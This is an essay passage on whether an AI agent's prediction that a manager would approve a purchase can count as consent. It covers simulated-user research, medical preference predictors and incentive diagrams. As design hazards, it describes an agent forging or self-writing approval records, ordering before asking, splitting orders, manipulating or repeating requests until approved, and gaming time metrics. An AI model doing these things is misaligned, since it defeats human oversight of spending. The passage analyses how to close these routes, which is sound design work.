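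These results apply to models that know only someone's demographics. Park and colleagues roughly halved several distortions by using interviews and survey answers, including the tendency to sort people's opinions too neatly by ideology. The gap in accuracy between political groups shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, about the same as the gap between those groups in how consistent people's own answers were. Even with 500 answers from each person, the twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

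A company can check for such problems before it relies on simulated answers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) examines what human evidence about the specific question would justify trusting those answers, and when it would be better to correct or abandon them. Prediction-powered inference is one way to correct averages.

### How simulated users work

Developers often test agents with a simulated user because hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. AuthorizationBench used one, as did several of the experiments that trained models to ask questions. These studies' conclusions depend partly on whether a real user would have behaved the same way.

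*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the user in 2,620 tests. Each test begins with a request that deliberately leaves something out. In one, the user has heard about a big game and wants to know when it is. The simulated user also has a hidden list of details, in this case the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October. The agent has to ask for what it needs, and the simulated user includes the relevant details in its reply. After the agent gives its final answer, the same model writes a follow-up request that builds on the conversation. Each test has two follow-ups.

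Before a message reaches the agent, the model can check it for eleven kinds of fault, such as claiming that the agent said something it didn't. If the model finds one, it rewrites the message. In a trial with 1,272 messages, it rewrote 536. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, people preferred the new version 63% of the time. This is evidence that the messages improved, but it doesn't show that real users would have sent them.

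The best of nine agents completed 69.6% of individual requests, but completed all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. Gholami and colleagues point out that these scores partly depend on what the simulated user said. The simulated user also always has the missing detail, whereas real users may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question.

### Simulated users against real ones

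*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests about flights and online shopping. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, with success rates of up to 77.8%.

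The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They gave more information at the start and cooperated when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

The models' ratings were also poor substitutes for people's. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations as people. Its scores were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for the overall experience, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. Training an agent on these ratings would do less to improve the parts of a conversation that annoy people than training it on people's ratings.

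Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it how real customers behave. Over 50 tasks, some of its behaviour did become more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They call this a small first experiment, so better prompts might still work.

The people in this study were also role-playing as customers, with goals the researchers gave them. They came mostly from one English-speaking American population and dealt with one main agent. Real customers with their own money at stake could differ from the models even more.

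Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent had succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time with a simulated user, with equal numbers of tasks at each success rate, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with American participants was close, at 45.2%, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. At each level of difficulty, the simulated and human success rates differed by 15 percentage points on average. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

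Part of this pattern may be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each, so some tasks probably landed at the extremes by luck and would have moved towards the middle in a second test. This kind of luck can't explain why the mismatch was 11.7 points for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, so a company that tested its product only in simulation would miss a problem that affects some customers much more than others.

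The choice of simulator affected the results too. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference of that size could easily change which of two agents looks better.

### When users object

For an agent that needs approval, the most important thing to predict is when a person will object. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied this using real chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. Huang selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said, had several language models write the user's next message, and compared those messages with the real ones.

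| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them. GPT-6 Luna objected equally often whether or not the assistant disagreed. The larger Claude models objected more when it disagreed, but they objected far more often than people did. Haiku 4.5 came closest to people, although Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, so Haiku's figures are less certain.

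Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. Luna objected 16% of the time when the assistant endorsed a claim that another model judged correct, and 58% of the time when that model judged the claim incorrect. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

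This problem differs from the excessive cooperation that Zhou and colleagues found, but a simulator can have both. It may not complain about an agent's clumsy service, yet still correct the agent's facts. If such a simulator stood in for a manager in a test of a purchasing agent, it might object to an error in the delivery charge but accept a supplier that the real manager dislikes for personal reasons.

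Huang didn't assign challenges and endorsements at random, and language models did the labelling, including judging what was correct. Labels from a second model gave similar results for Luna's sensitivity to correctness, but some of Huang's alternative judges didn't find the same gap between how Luna and real users respond to disagreement. Huang therefore recommends testing each simulator separately.

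*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) suggests separate tests for whether a simulator supports reliable comparisons between agents, whether it reproduces the behaviour of users in general, and whether it represents a particular user. Passing one doesn't guarantee passing another. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds.

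### Which answers are predictable

Predictions tend to work best for averages on familiar subjects, for the stable opinions of people who have revealed a lot about themselves, and for routine permissions from people who decide consistently. The subject made a large difference in the study of data permissions. Participants largely agreed about sharing their music history or hobbies, but were split almost evenly over account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers. One participant readily shared data about travel and health but usually refused to share data about finance and shopping, and the system correctly predicted only 49% of that person's decisions.

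Predictions are less reliable for choices about money, reactions to something new, and objections. A company often wants an agent to ask a person in these cases, for example before placing an expensive order with an unknown supplier.

Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose the manager would refuse 30 of the next 1,000 orders. An agent that always predicts approval is 97% accurate but places all 30 unwanted orders. Another agent correctly predicts 20 of the refusals, but also predicts refusal for 40 orders that the manager would approve. It makes 50 mistakes, so its accuracy is only 95%. However, if it asks the manager whenever it predicts a refusal, it asks 60 questions and places only 10 unwanted orders.

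## Whether a predicted yes can count as consent

An agent that asks only when it predicts a refusal places 940 of those 1,000 orders without asking. The manager would have approved 930 of them, so the company nearly always gets what it wants. But the company's rule requires the manager to approve every order, and a correctly predicted yes may not be an approval at all. The argument against counting it as one has three premises and a conclusion:

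1. Some acts are permissible only if a particular person authorises them.
2. Authorising an act is something that person does.
3. A forecast that the person would authorise the act, however accurate, is not the person doing so.
4. Therefore, a forecast can't make such an act permissible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the 930 orders had approval must reject at least one premise. Many acts need nobody's permission, and the argument allows an agent to rely on forecasts for those. It also allows an agent to use forecasts to decide which requests are worth making.

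### Agreements that nobody made

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used a similar distinction to criticise John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls had defended certain principles by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that nobody had actually agreed to anything, and that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

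In one of Dworkin's examples, poker players find in the middle of a hand that a card is missing from the deck. One player wants to abandon the hand, and another refuses because they are about to win. Perhaps everyone would have accepted a rule about missing cards before the game. Dworkin argues that saying so only means that the rule is fair, and that the imaginary agreement adds nothing. An agent that defends a purchase by saying the manager would have approved it is likewise claiming that the purchase was sensible, which the manager could have disputed if asked.

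Dworkin points out that actually agreeing to a contract is a strong reason to hold people to it, even if they misjudged their own interests when they signed. If the manager approves forty chairs that turn out to be uncomfortable, the company can hold the manager responsible. But if the agent only predicted the approval, the manager can truthfully say, "I would have agreed, but I didn't," and no one at the company made the decision.

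Dworkin also imagines someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday and learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. It wouldn't be fair for a court to force a sale at $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that the owner would have accepted that price on Monday. An agent that predicts a manager's approval from last year's orders can make a similar mistake, because the manager may have learned something since then.

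But Dworkin accepts that what someone would have agreed to is sometimes relevant. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later objects. Dworkin says the man has lost nothing by not being consulted, because he would have consented at the time. This is the essay's best support for the opposing view. The 930 orders look more like the transfusion than the painting, because the manager would have said yes to each one when the agent placed it.

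Yet the same reasoning would let a surgeon operate on an awake patient without asking, as long as the patient would have agreed. Most people would think the surgeon had wronged the patient, who lost the chance to ask questions, set conditions or refuse. The unconscious man had already lost that chance. Dworkin's example shows that a forecast can help to justify an act when nobody can ask the person affected, but it doesn't show that the man consented.

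### An election without votes

Isaac Asimov's 1955 short story "Franchise" takes the idea much further. A computer called Multivac chooses one person to question, then combines the answers with other data to work out how an election would have turned out. Nobody else takes part. If the computer were never wrong and everyone knew it, the winner would be the candidate most voters would have chosen, and the country would save the expense of an election. If elections exist only to find out which candidate has the most support, the prediction can fully replace them.

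Elections are also supposed to give the winner a right to govern, though, and most people would say that this right comes from the votes. Experience with inaccurate polls may explain part of people's distrust of a perfect forecast, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. If the citizens first held a referendum, adopted Multivac as their electoral system, and kept the power to abolish it, its forecasts would be exactly as accurate as before, but the winner would have a much better claim to office because the citizens had authorised the method.

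Some philosophers would reject the premise that authorising is something a person does, because they hold that consent is a state of mind and that saying yes only reports it. On that view, a system that could tell what the manager had already decided could detect consent without hearing an answer. But the manager had never heard of most of the 930 orders, so there was no decision to detect. For those orders, the forecast was about a decision the manager would have made only if the agent had asked.

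### Predicting what patients would choose

The debate about predicted consent is most developed in medicine, because doctors often have to treat people who can't say whether they consent. In many countries a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for the patient under a standard called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper, divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the right choice is the one the patient would have made. Better predictions help only with the factual question.

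Relatives and other surrogates often fail to predict which treatments a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. A follow-up paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, reports that the studies covered 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*.

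A predictor can be highly accurate overall and still miss most refusals, as with the agent that always predicts approval. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports a test with 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who would have refused it.

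In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) gives a simplified example in which 90% of unmarried 34-year-old men with a college degree prefer one treatment to another, so the model estimates a 90% probability that a patient who fits this description prefers it too.

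Critics objected that such a model uses information about groups, not about the individual patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggested training a language model further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. The model would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how much they would want relatives involved, and how certain they would be. Ideally, the patient would have agreed to this beforehand and chosen which material the system could use.

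Earp's group acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) that by April 2026 they had not finished or formally tested a prototype. Starke and colleagues had already built something simpler, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on the kind of data found in health records, and one on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. That is close to the 68% for surrogates in the older review, although the two figures come from different people and different questions.

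Nobody can fully check a system that predicts incapacitated patients' choices on the patients it is for. Earp and colleagues point out that these patients can't confirm a prediction, and that even those who recover may answer differently than they would have before they fell ill. Researchers therefore have to test predictors on healthy people's answers to imagined situations, whereas a company can usually ask its manager what they think.

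### Overriding a refusal

Sharadin tests the idea with an extreme case, which no advocate of predictors supports. A patient signs an advance directive, a document that sets out treatment wishes ahead of time, refusing palliative care in certain circumstances. When those circumstances arise, the hospital gives the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with the patient's characteristics want it. People can be wrong about their own wishes, so the forecast might be a better guide to them than the document. But the patient still seems to have a complaint, even if, as Sharadin assumes, they wrote the directive only to get the treatment they prefer.

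Sharadin compares this to a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits a car in a city where one company runs 99% of the blue buses, and a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the other company. The percentage seems to outweigh the witness, but most American courts wouldn't find the larger company liable on the basis of that percentage.

One explanation for both cases is that relying on statistics treats people's choices as if group membership had caused them. Sharadin leans toward the opposite explanation, that nothing is really wrong. A dinner guest who has learned that public-radio listeners tend to prefer wine might take wine to a host who listens to public radio. The guest can still regard the host's taste as the host's own. The host might feel insulted on hearing the reason, but Sharadin thinks a fuller explanation should remove the insult. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled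 by the bus case should also be troubled by preference predictors.

Sharadin allows for other explanations, and the distinction between authorising and predicting provides one. The patient refused the care. A forecast might show that the refusal was a mistake, but it doesn't withdraw the refusal. The wine example can't test this explanation, because a guest doesn't need the host's permission to bring a bottle. A personalised predictor that used the patient's own emails instead of group statistics would answer the objection about groups, but not the objection that the patient refused.

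In a later commentary, *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin (2019) raises a further problem. Designers have to decide which facts a predictor should use and how to weigh them, and more than one choice can be reasonable. Two reasonable models could therefore disagree about the same patient. If a predicted yes were consent and a predicted no were refusal, the patient would have both accepted and refused the treatment. A company that rewards its agent for speed would also create an incentive to use whichever model predicts yes more often.

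People may also care how others work out what they want. Mainz (2022) bases an objection on this in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*. Someone might not want a hospital to infer their wishes from their social media posts, for instance, even if the inference was correct. Earp and colleagues (2024) answer that use of the predictor should be voluntary where possible, and that people should be able to exclude data sources. This is a good answer for anyone who made those choices in advance. For everyone else, the predictor could try to infer whether the patient would permit its use, but the result would still be only a prediction. Earp and colleagues list several options for patients who never gave permission, from asking relatives to going ahead anyway, and don't choose among them.

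### A last resort or an equivalent

The bioethicist Marco Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that giving patients the "right" treatment isn't the same as respecting their autonomy. One of Annoni's arguments is that if it were, the same would hold for patients who can decide for themselves, and a doctor could secretly give such a patient a placebo on the reasonable assumption that the patient would want it. Annoni still sees a use for predictors, because they could honour a patient's identity and relieve the burden on relatives.

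Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that this doesn't follow. When patients can choose, their current choices have clear priority, and deceiving them undermines those choices even if the result fits their values. When they can't, doctors should look to an advance directive and only then to more general evidence of the patient's values. They argue that following those values respects the person more than relying only on other people's view of what is best. This seems right as far as it goes, and it makes prediction a last resort. Even the leading advocates of personalised prediction don't claim that it can replace the answer of someone able to give one.

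A real answer also takes precedence when it conflicts with a prediction. If the agent is certain that the manager will refuse an order, but the manager approves it, the order is approved despite the prediction. If predictions and answers were equivalent, it would be unclear which to follow.

The transfusion is acceptable because the man can't answer in time and waiting could kill him. Similarly, if a pipe burst in the office at night and an agent couldn't reach the manager, calling a plumber would be reasonable, even under a rule that requires approval for all spending. The agent should then report that it acted without approval, since writing "approved" on the form would still be false. This exception doesn't cover an order for chairs that has to wait until after lunch.

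### Permission given in advance

Earp and colleagues also argue that Annoni's standard is too strict because medicine accepts many practices without fresh consent. Their examples are advance directives, broad consent to research on stored samples, repeat prescriptions and emergency treatment. Emergency treatment relies on the patient being unable to answer. The other three normally rely on something the patient did earlier, so they fit the premise that authorising is an act, though the act can come before the treatment.

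A purchasing agent can have a *standing permission* of the same kind. If the manager says in January that the agent may buy paper and ink for up to $100, an order in June has the manager's approval. The manager can also tell the agent to buy whatever it expects the manager to approve. If the agent then honestly mispredicts, the order is unwanted but authorised. Had the manager said "buy whatever I would approve", the same order would be unauthorised. In both cases the manager has to grant the permission, and the agent can't create it by predicting that the manager would grant it.

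Standing permission covers only what the person had in mind or clearly left open, and people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. A permission the manager gave in January may therefore no longer reflect what they want in June, although the manager, unlike an unconscious patient, can withdraw it.

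Forecasts can help obtain permission of this kind. Earp and colleagues (2026) report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could draft an advance directive, which the person would correct and approve while still able to. Similarly, an agent could draft a list of purchases it expects the manager never to question. Once the manager has read and agreed to the list, the agent's permission no longer depends on whether the forecast was accurate.

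### Small acts and unwelcome questions

Someone who borrows a colleague's pen for a minute is usually predicting that the colleague won't mind. Hardly anyone would call this wrong, even though the pen belongs to someone else. So the premise about acts that need authorisation must either exclude some very small acts or treat social custom as a standing permission that everyone knows about. But if the colleague turns out to mind, the borrower should apologise, and it would be strange to insist that the colleague had agreed.

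An AI agent needs to be more cautious than a person about acting on a predicted yes, because it can act thousands of times. If it decides for itself which orders are too small to need approval, it could spend a large sum through many small orders.

People can also find being asked about an act more annoying than the act itself. A manager who has to approve every box of staples may well wish the agent would stop asking. That annoyance is a reason to ask less often, but it isn't permission, because someone can resent a question and still say no. The agent can instead ask once whether the manager wants to hear about such orders. If the manager says no, the agent has standing permission to place them.

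### When an answer is only evidence

The case for prediction is strongest where a person's answer matters only as evidence of what would be good for them, as with a host's taste in wine or an employee's preference for one free snack over another. If a forecast is more accurate than the person's hurried reply, acting on it may serve them better than asking. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown would have been safer if the classifier had decided for them.

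Some philosophers would extend this to consent in general. They think people need the power to refuse because others would otherwise misjudge or ignore their interests, so a good enough forecast would make that power unnecessary. Some evidence suggests that patients care a great deal about accuracy. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they learned that relatives often don't know what a patient would want.

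But people who welcome a forecast may still want to decide what to do with it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported using predictors. The other five said they would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Still, a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made.

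Even someone who values consent only for its results has reason to care who predicts it. A doctor seldom gains from predicting that a patient would want a transfusion, but the purchasing agent gains from every yes it predicts. If the agent could treat its own predictions as approvals, the approval rule would stop protecting the company in exactly the cases where the agent's score gives it an incentive to predict wrongly.

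The company may have required approval only to catch bad purchases, and forecasts might one day catch more of them than a tired manager does. That would be a good reason for the company to change its rule and let the agent rely on forecasts for some or all orders, which would authorise those orders in advance. Until then, the agent still has to ask for approval, though it can cite its record of accurate forecasts as a reason to change the rule.

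## How to specify that the real answer is required

If the company keeps its rule that the manager approves every order, it needs an objective that a forecast can't satisfy, such as "Complete orders the manager has approved." This refers to an event that must happen before the agent places the order, however confident the agent is that the manager would approve. "Complete orders the manager approves of" doesn't work because it describes the manager's attitude, which the agent can estimate without contacting anyone.

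Changing the tense isn't enough, because the company's software checks a record of the event, and an agent that can write to that record can make it show whatever the objective requires. The objective has to require an approval that came before the order, and the company has to make sure only the manager can create one. The agent can still get an approval by asking the manager.

### Rewriting the purchasing agent's objective

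The table starts with the company's current score and tightens it step by step.

| Objective | What it still permits |
|---|---|
| Complete as many orders per hour as possible. | Buying anything, whatever the manager thinks of it |
| Complete orders the manager would approve. | Acting on a forecast |
| Complete orders whose approval field contains a yes. | Filling in the field, or copying in a yes from a self-written user turn |
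| Complete orders the manager has approved in a system the agent can't write to. | Ordering first and getting approval later, or using approval for ten chairs to buy forty |
| Complete orders for which the manager approved the supplier, quantity and price beforehand. | Placing unapproved orders as well, because they lose nothing |
| The same, with a deduction for every order placed without such an approval. | Wording requests to get a yes, and favouring whatever the manager approves fastest |

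Instructions can easily omit the requirement that approval come before the order. Without it, an agent that is 97% sure the manager will say yes could order the chairs at once and request approval afterwards. It would nearly always get a genuine approval, but the manager would be deciding whether to send back chairs that had already shipped.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest change is to penalize the agent for every order the manager turns out not to want. This puts the harm L back into the rule for asking, so the agent asks when it is unsure. It still guesses when it is confident, because the penalty applies only to wrong guesses. The penalty also depends on someone noticing the mistake. If an unwanted order loses the agent 100 points and asking loses it 5, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%. If the company notices only one unwanted order in ten, the average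 penalty drops to 10 points and the threshold drops to 50%. The company could deduct 1,000 points for each one it notices, but a mistaken complaint would then lose the agent ten times as many points.

Penalising the agent for every *unapproved* order, wanted or not, is easier to enforce. The company only has to compare its list of orders with its list of approvals, which takes no judgement and can catch every case. But the agent would lose points even for correct guesses. A company that wants the manager's authorisation for its own sake should accept that, but one that only wants good purchases may find it wasteful.

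If an AI system gets no credit without a recorded reply, it gains nothing by guessing, but the manager has to spend time replying. A thousand requests at one minute each take nearly 17 hours, and approval fatigue may make many of the answers careless. The requirement works best for orders that the manager will actually read about.

Developers can guard against forged and invented approvals by keeping the manager's replies out of the agent's own text. Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its agent software describes one way to do this. When Claude tries to use a tool that no rule has already allowed, or asks the user a question, the software pauses and calls a function in the developer's application. The application shows the request to the person and returns their answer. If Claude writes "yes, go ahead" in its transcript, the software stays paused because the function hasn't returned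 anything. The application can also change an action before allowing it, so a manager could cut an order of forty chairs to ten.

This protection depends on the developer's code and settings. A developer can write a function that returns an approval without asking anyone. Permission rules also run before the function, so a rule that allows all purchases would bypass the manager unless the developer separately checks calls that a rule has already allowed. Helper agents that Claude starts can't use the tool for asking the user questions, so a helper that lacks a fact may have to guess or report back without it.

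A stricter version requires the person to approve with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), describe ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026. Before the agent pays for something, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a scan. The agent never sees the real card details. A model can't produce a scan by writing text, and each approval covers one specific purchase rather than shopping in general. The user has to be present every time, which is reasonable for someone buying a sweater but impractical for a firm that places 1,000 orders a day.

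The company can also stop counting the time the agent spends waiting. Suppose the agent handles one order at a time, works on each for 2 minutes and then waits 58 minutes for the manager's approval. It completes one order an hour, and skipping approval would raise that to 30. If the company counts only the agent's working time, the rate is 30 orders an hour either way. The agent could abuse this by sending half-finished requests and doing the rest of its work while the clock is stopped, so the clock should stop only when the agent is idle. The delay remains, and the company has to shorten it some other way, perhaps by having a second person approve orders.

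### When nobody replies

An approval rule should also state what the agent does if no answer comes. Otherwise the software's developers make that choice, as they did with the question timeouts in coding agents. The agent can wait, take a step it can undo, or stop and report that it got no answer.

| Unanswered request | What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forty chairs for next quarter | Waits and works on other orders | The order may sit for days |
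| A printer whose discount ends tonight | Reserves it with free cancellation | Someone may have to cancel the reservation |
| Catering for an event that starts in an hour | Closes the request and reports that nobody answered | The guests get no lunch |

Waiting for a person's answer is easier if the software supports it. According to Anthropic's guide, a request can stay open indefinitely. For very long waits, the developer can have the program save its session, shut down, and resume later. The program then doesn't have to keep running until the answer arrives, which removes one reason to set a timer.

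Allowing a reversible step has some risk because the agent has to judge what it can undo. For example, a reservation with free cancellation until midnight can no longer be cancelled for free the next morning. The company could list the steps it allows, such as reserving goods or saving a draft, and require the agent to undo them before any deadline passes.

In Anthropic's sample code, anything the user types other than "y" counts as a refusal. That is safe for the order in question, but the company should log silence separately, as "no reply". If it logs silence as a refusal and later trains another agent on the log, that agent might wrongly learn that the manager dislikes orders that arrive at lunchtime.

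### Reserving decisions for a person

The company could list the decisions that need the manager's approval, such as choosing new suppliers or spending more than $500, and give the agent standing permission for the rest. This saves the manager time, but it also lets the agent make any important decision missing from the list.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news article about OpenAI's latest rules for its models, describes a case that a limit on amounts would miss. A user has allowed ChatGPT to pay one supplier's recurring invoices without asking, as long as each is under $5,000. If the supplier's bank details change, ChatGPT has to stop, even if the invoice is within the limit. Clubic notes that fraudsters who pose as suppliers often start by requesting such a change. The company should therefore also list the changes that suspend a permission. It also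 needs a cap on total spending, or the agent could split a large order into small ones.

### Asking too often, or asking for a yes

These remedies can make an agent ask too much. If it loses points for unapproved orders but not for questions, it does best by asking about everything, including which shade of white paper to buy. Deducting a few points for each question, based on the manager's time, would discourage this. The deduction should apply only to optional questions, because an agent that loses points for compulsory approval requests may drop small orders to avoid making those requests.

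An agent that earns credit only for approved orders also has a reason to influence the manager's answer. It could leave the cheaper supplier out of the request, send the request late on a Friday, or try again after a refusal. If the manager mistakenly approves a bad order one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, an agent that submits the order up to seven times has a 52% chance of getting it approved. The approval would be real, recorded and given in advance, so it would satisfy every objective in the table.

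Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the way an agent frames a request may influence real people. Tests with scripted users, such as AuthorizationBench, can easily miss this.

The company can limit the agent's influence by having the ordering software fill in part of each request, including past prices and alternatives. It can also treat a refusal as final unless the order changes significantly. A more thorough remedy is to give the agent equal credit for placing an order after a yes and dropping it after a no. The agent then gains no more from a yes than from a no, but it also has no reason to find good orders, and it could raise its score by making requests that the manager is certain to refuse. The company would have to count only requests that came from its staff and measure quality separately, such as by whether people keep what they ordered. Those results take weeks to collect and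 are only a proxy for quality.

### Drawing the agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram can show whether an objective could give a system any reason to take a person's answer into account. It contains a decision, a score and the other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it decides. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove what such diagrams show about an agent that makes a single decision optimally.

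This diagram shows the purchasing agent when its score counts only orders with an approval on record:

```
past orders <---- manager's preferences ----> approval record
     |                                           |       |
     |                                           |       |
     +-------> [ place the order? ] <------------+       |
                        |                                |
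                        +---------> ( score ) <----------+
```

The manager's preferences affect both the orders they approved in the past and the approval record for the current order. The agent sees both but can't see the preferences directly. A different objective changes which arrows point to the score. If the score is orders per hour, the arrow from the approval record to the score disappears. If the score counts orders the manager *would* approve, that arrow starts from the manager's preferences instead.

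Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a *response incentive* if every best policy responds to changes in it. The test for whether a diagram allows one starts by deleting the arrow to the decision from each variable the agent sees that could teach it nothing more about the score, given its decision and everything else it sees. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram allows a response incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows still leads from that variable to the decision after these deletions.

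| Objective | Can the approval record matter to the decision? | Can past orders matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per hour | No | No |
| Orders the manager would approve | Yes | Yes |
| Orders with an approval on record | Yes | No |

When the score counts orders the manager would approve, the approval record and past orders are both evidence of the manager's preferences, so enough past orders can make the approval unnecessary. If the score instead counts orders with an approval on record, the agent can check whether the approval exists, and past orders add no information about its score. Predicting the manager's answer then doesn't help the agent decide whether to place an order, although it can still help the agent decide which orders to propose.

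The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose a placed order earns 1 point if it has an approval and 0 if it doesn't. An agent can then get the highest possible score by placing every order, without checking the record. If each unapproved order instead loses even a tenth of a point, the best policy has to depend on the record, but the diagram stays the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that it requires designers to know what causes what.

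Diagrams can also show whether an agent could gain by controlling the answer. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*, and it can exist for any variable on a path of arrows from the decision to the score. If the agent can fill in the approval record, a path runs from its action to the record and on to the score. Removing the agent's write access removes that path. The path through the wording of a request is harder to remove, because the wording affects the manager's impression of the order, which affects the reply and then the score. The company can't block that path completely without preventing the agent from asking.

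Everitt and colleagues suggest using a prediction to address a similar problem. A recommender rewarded for clicks could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would gain it nothing. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on if they had seen none of the recommender's other posts. Otherwise, the reward will again depend on the recommender's influence.

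If the company did the same with approvals, the agent would have no reason to pressure the manager, but it would also have no reason to wait for the manager's answer. The company can avoid this by using a separate forecast to score the quality of each proposed order, and having the payment system release money only after a real approval. The manager's approval would then not affect the agent's score, but the agent would still need it to spend money. The agent could still overoptimise against the forecast, but the manager could refuse the bad orders that resulted.

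*Agent Incentives* analyses the objective a system actually has. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a way to add incentives to agents while they run. It points out that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem, however people describe it. If the company announces a deduction for unapproved orders but leaves it out of the agent's training and instructions, the agent will behave as before.

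### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write general rules about when their models should guess and when they should check. OpenAI puts its rules in its Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI did this because its models now take more consequential actions and face situations their instructions don't address. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

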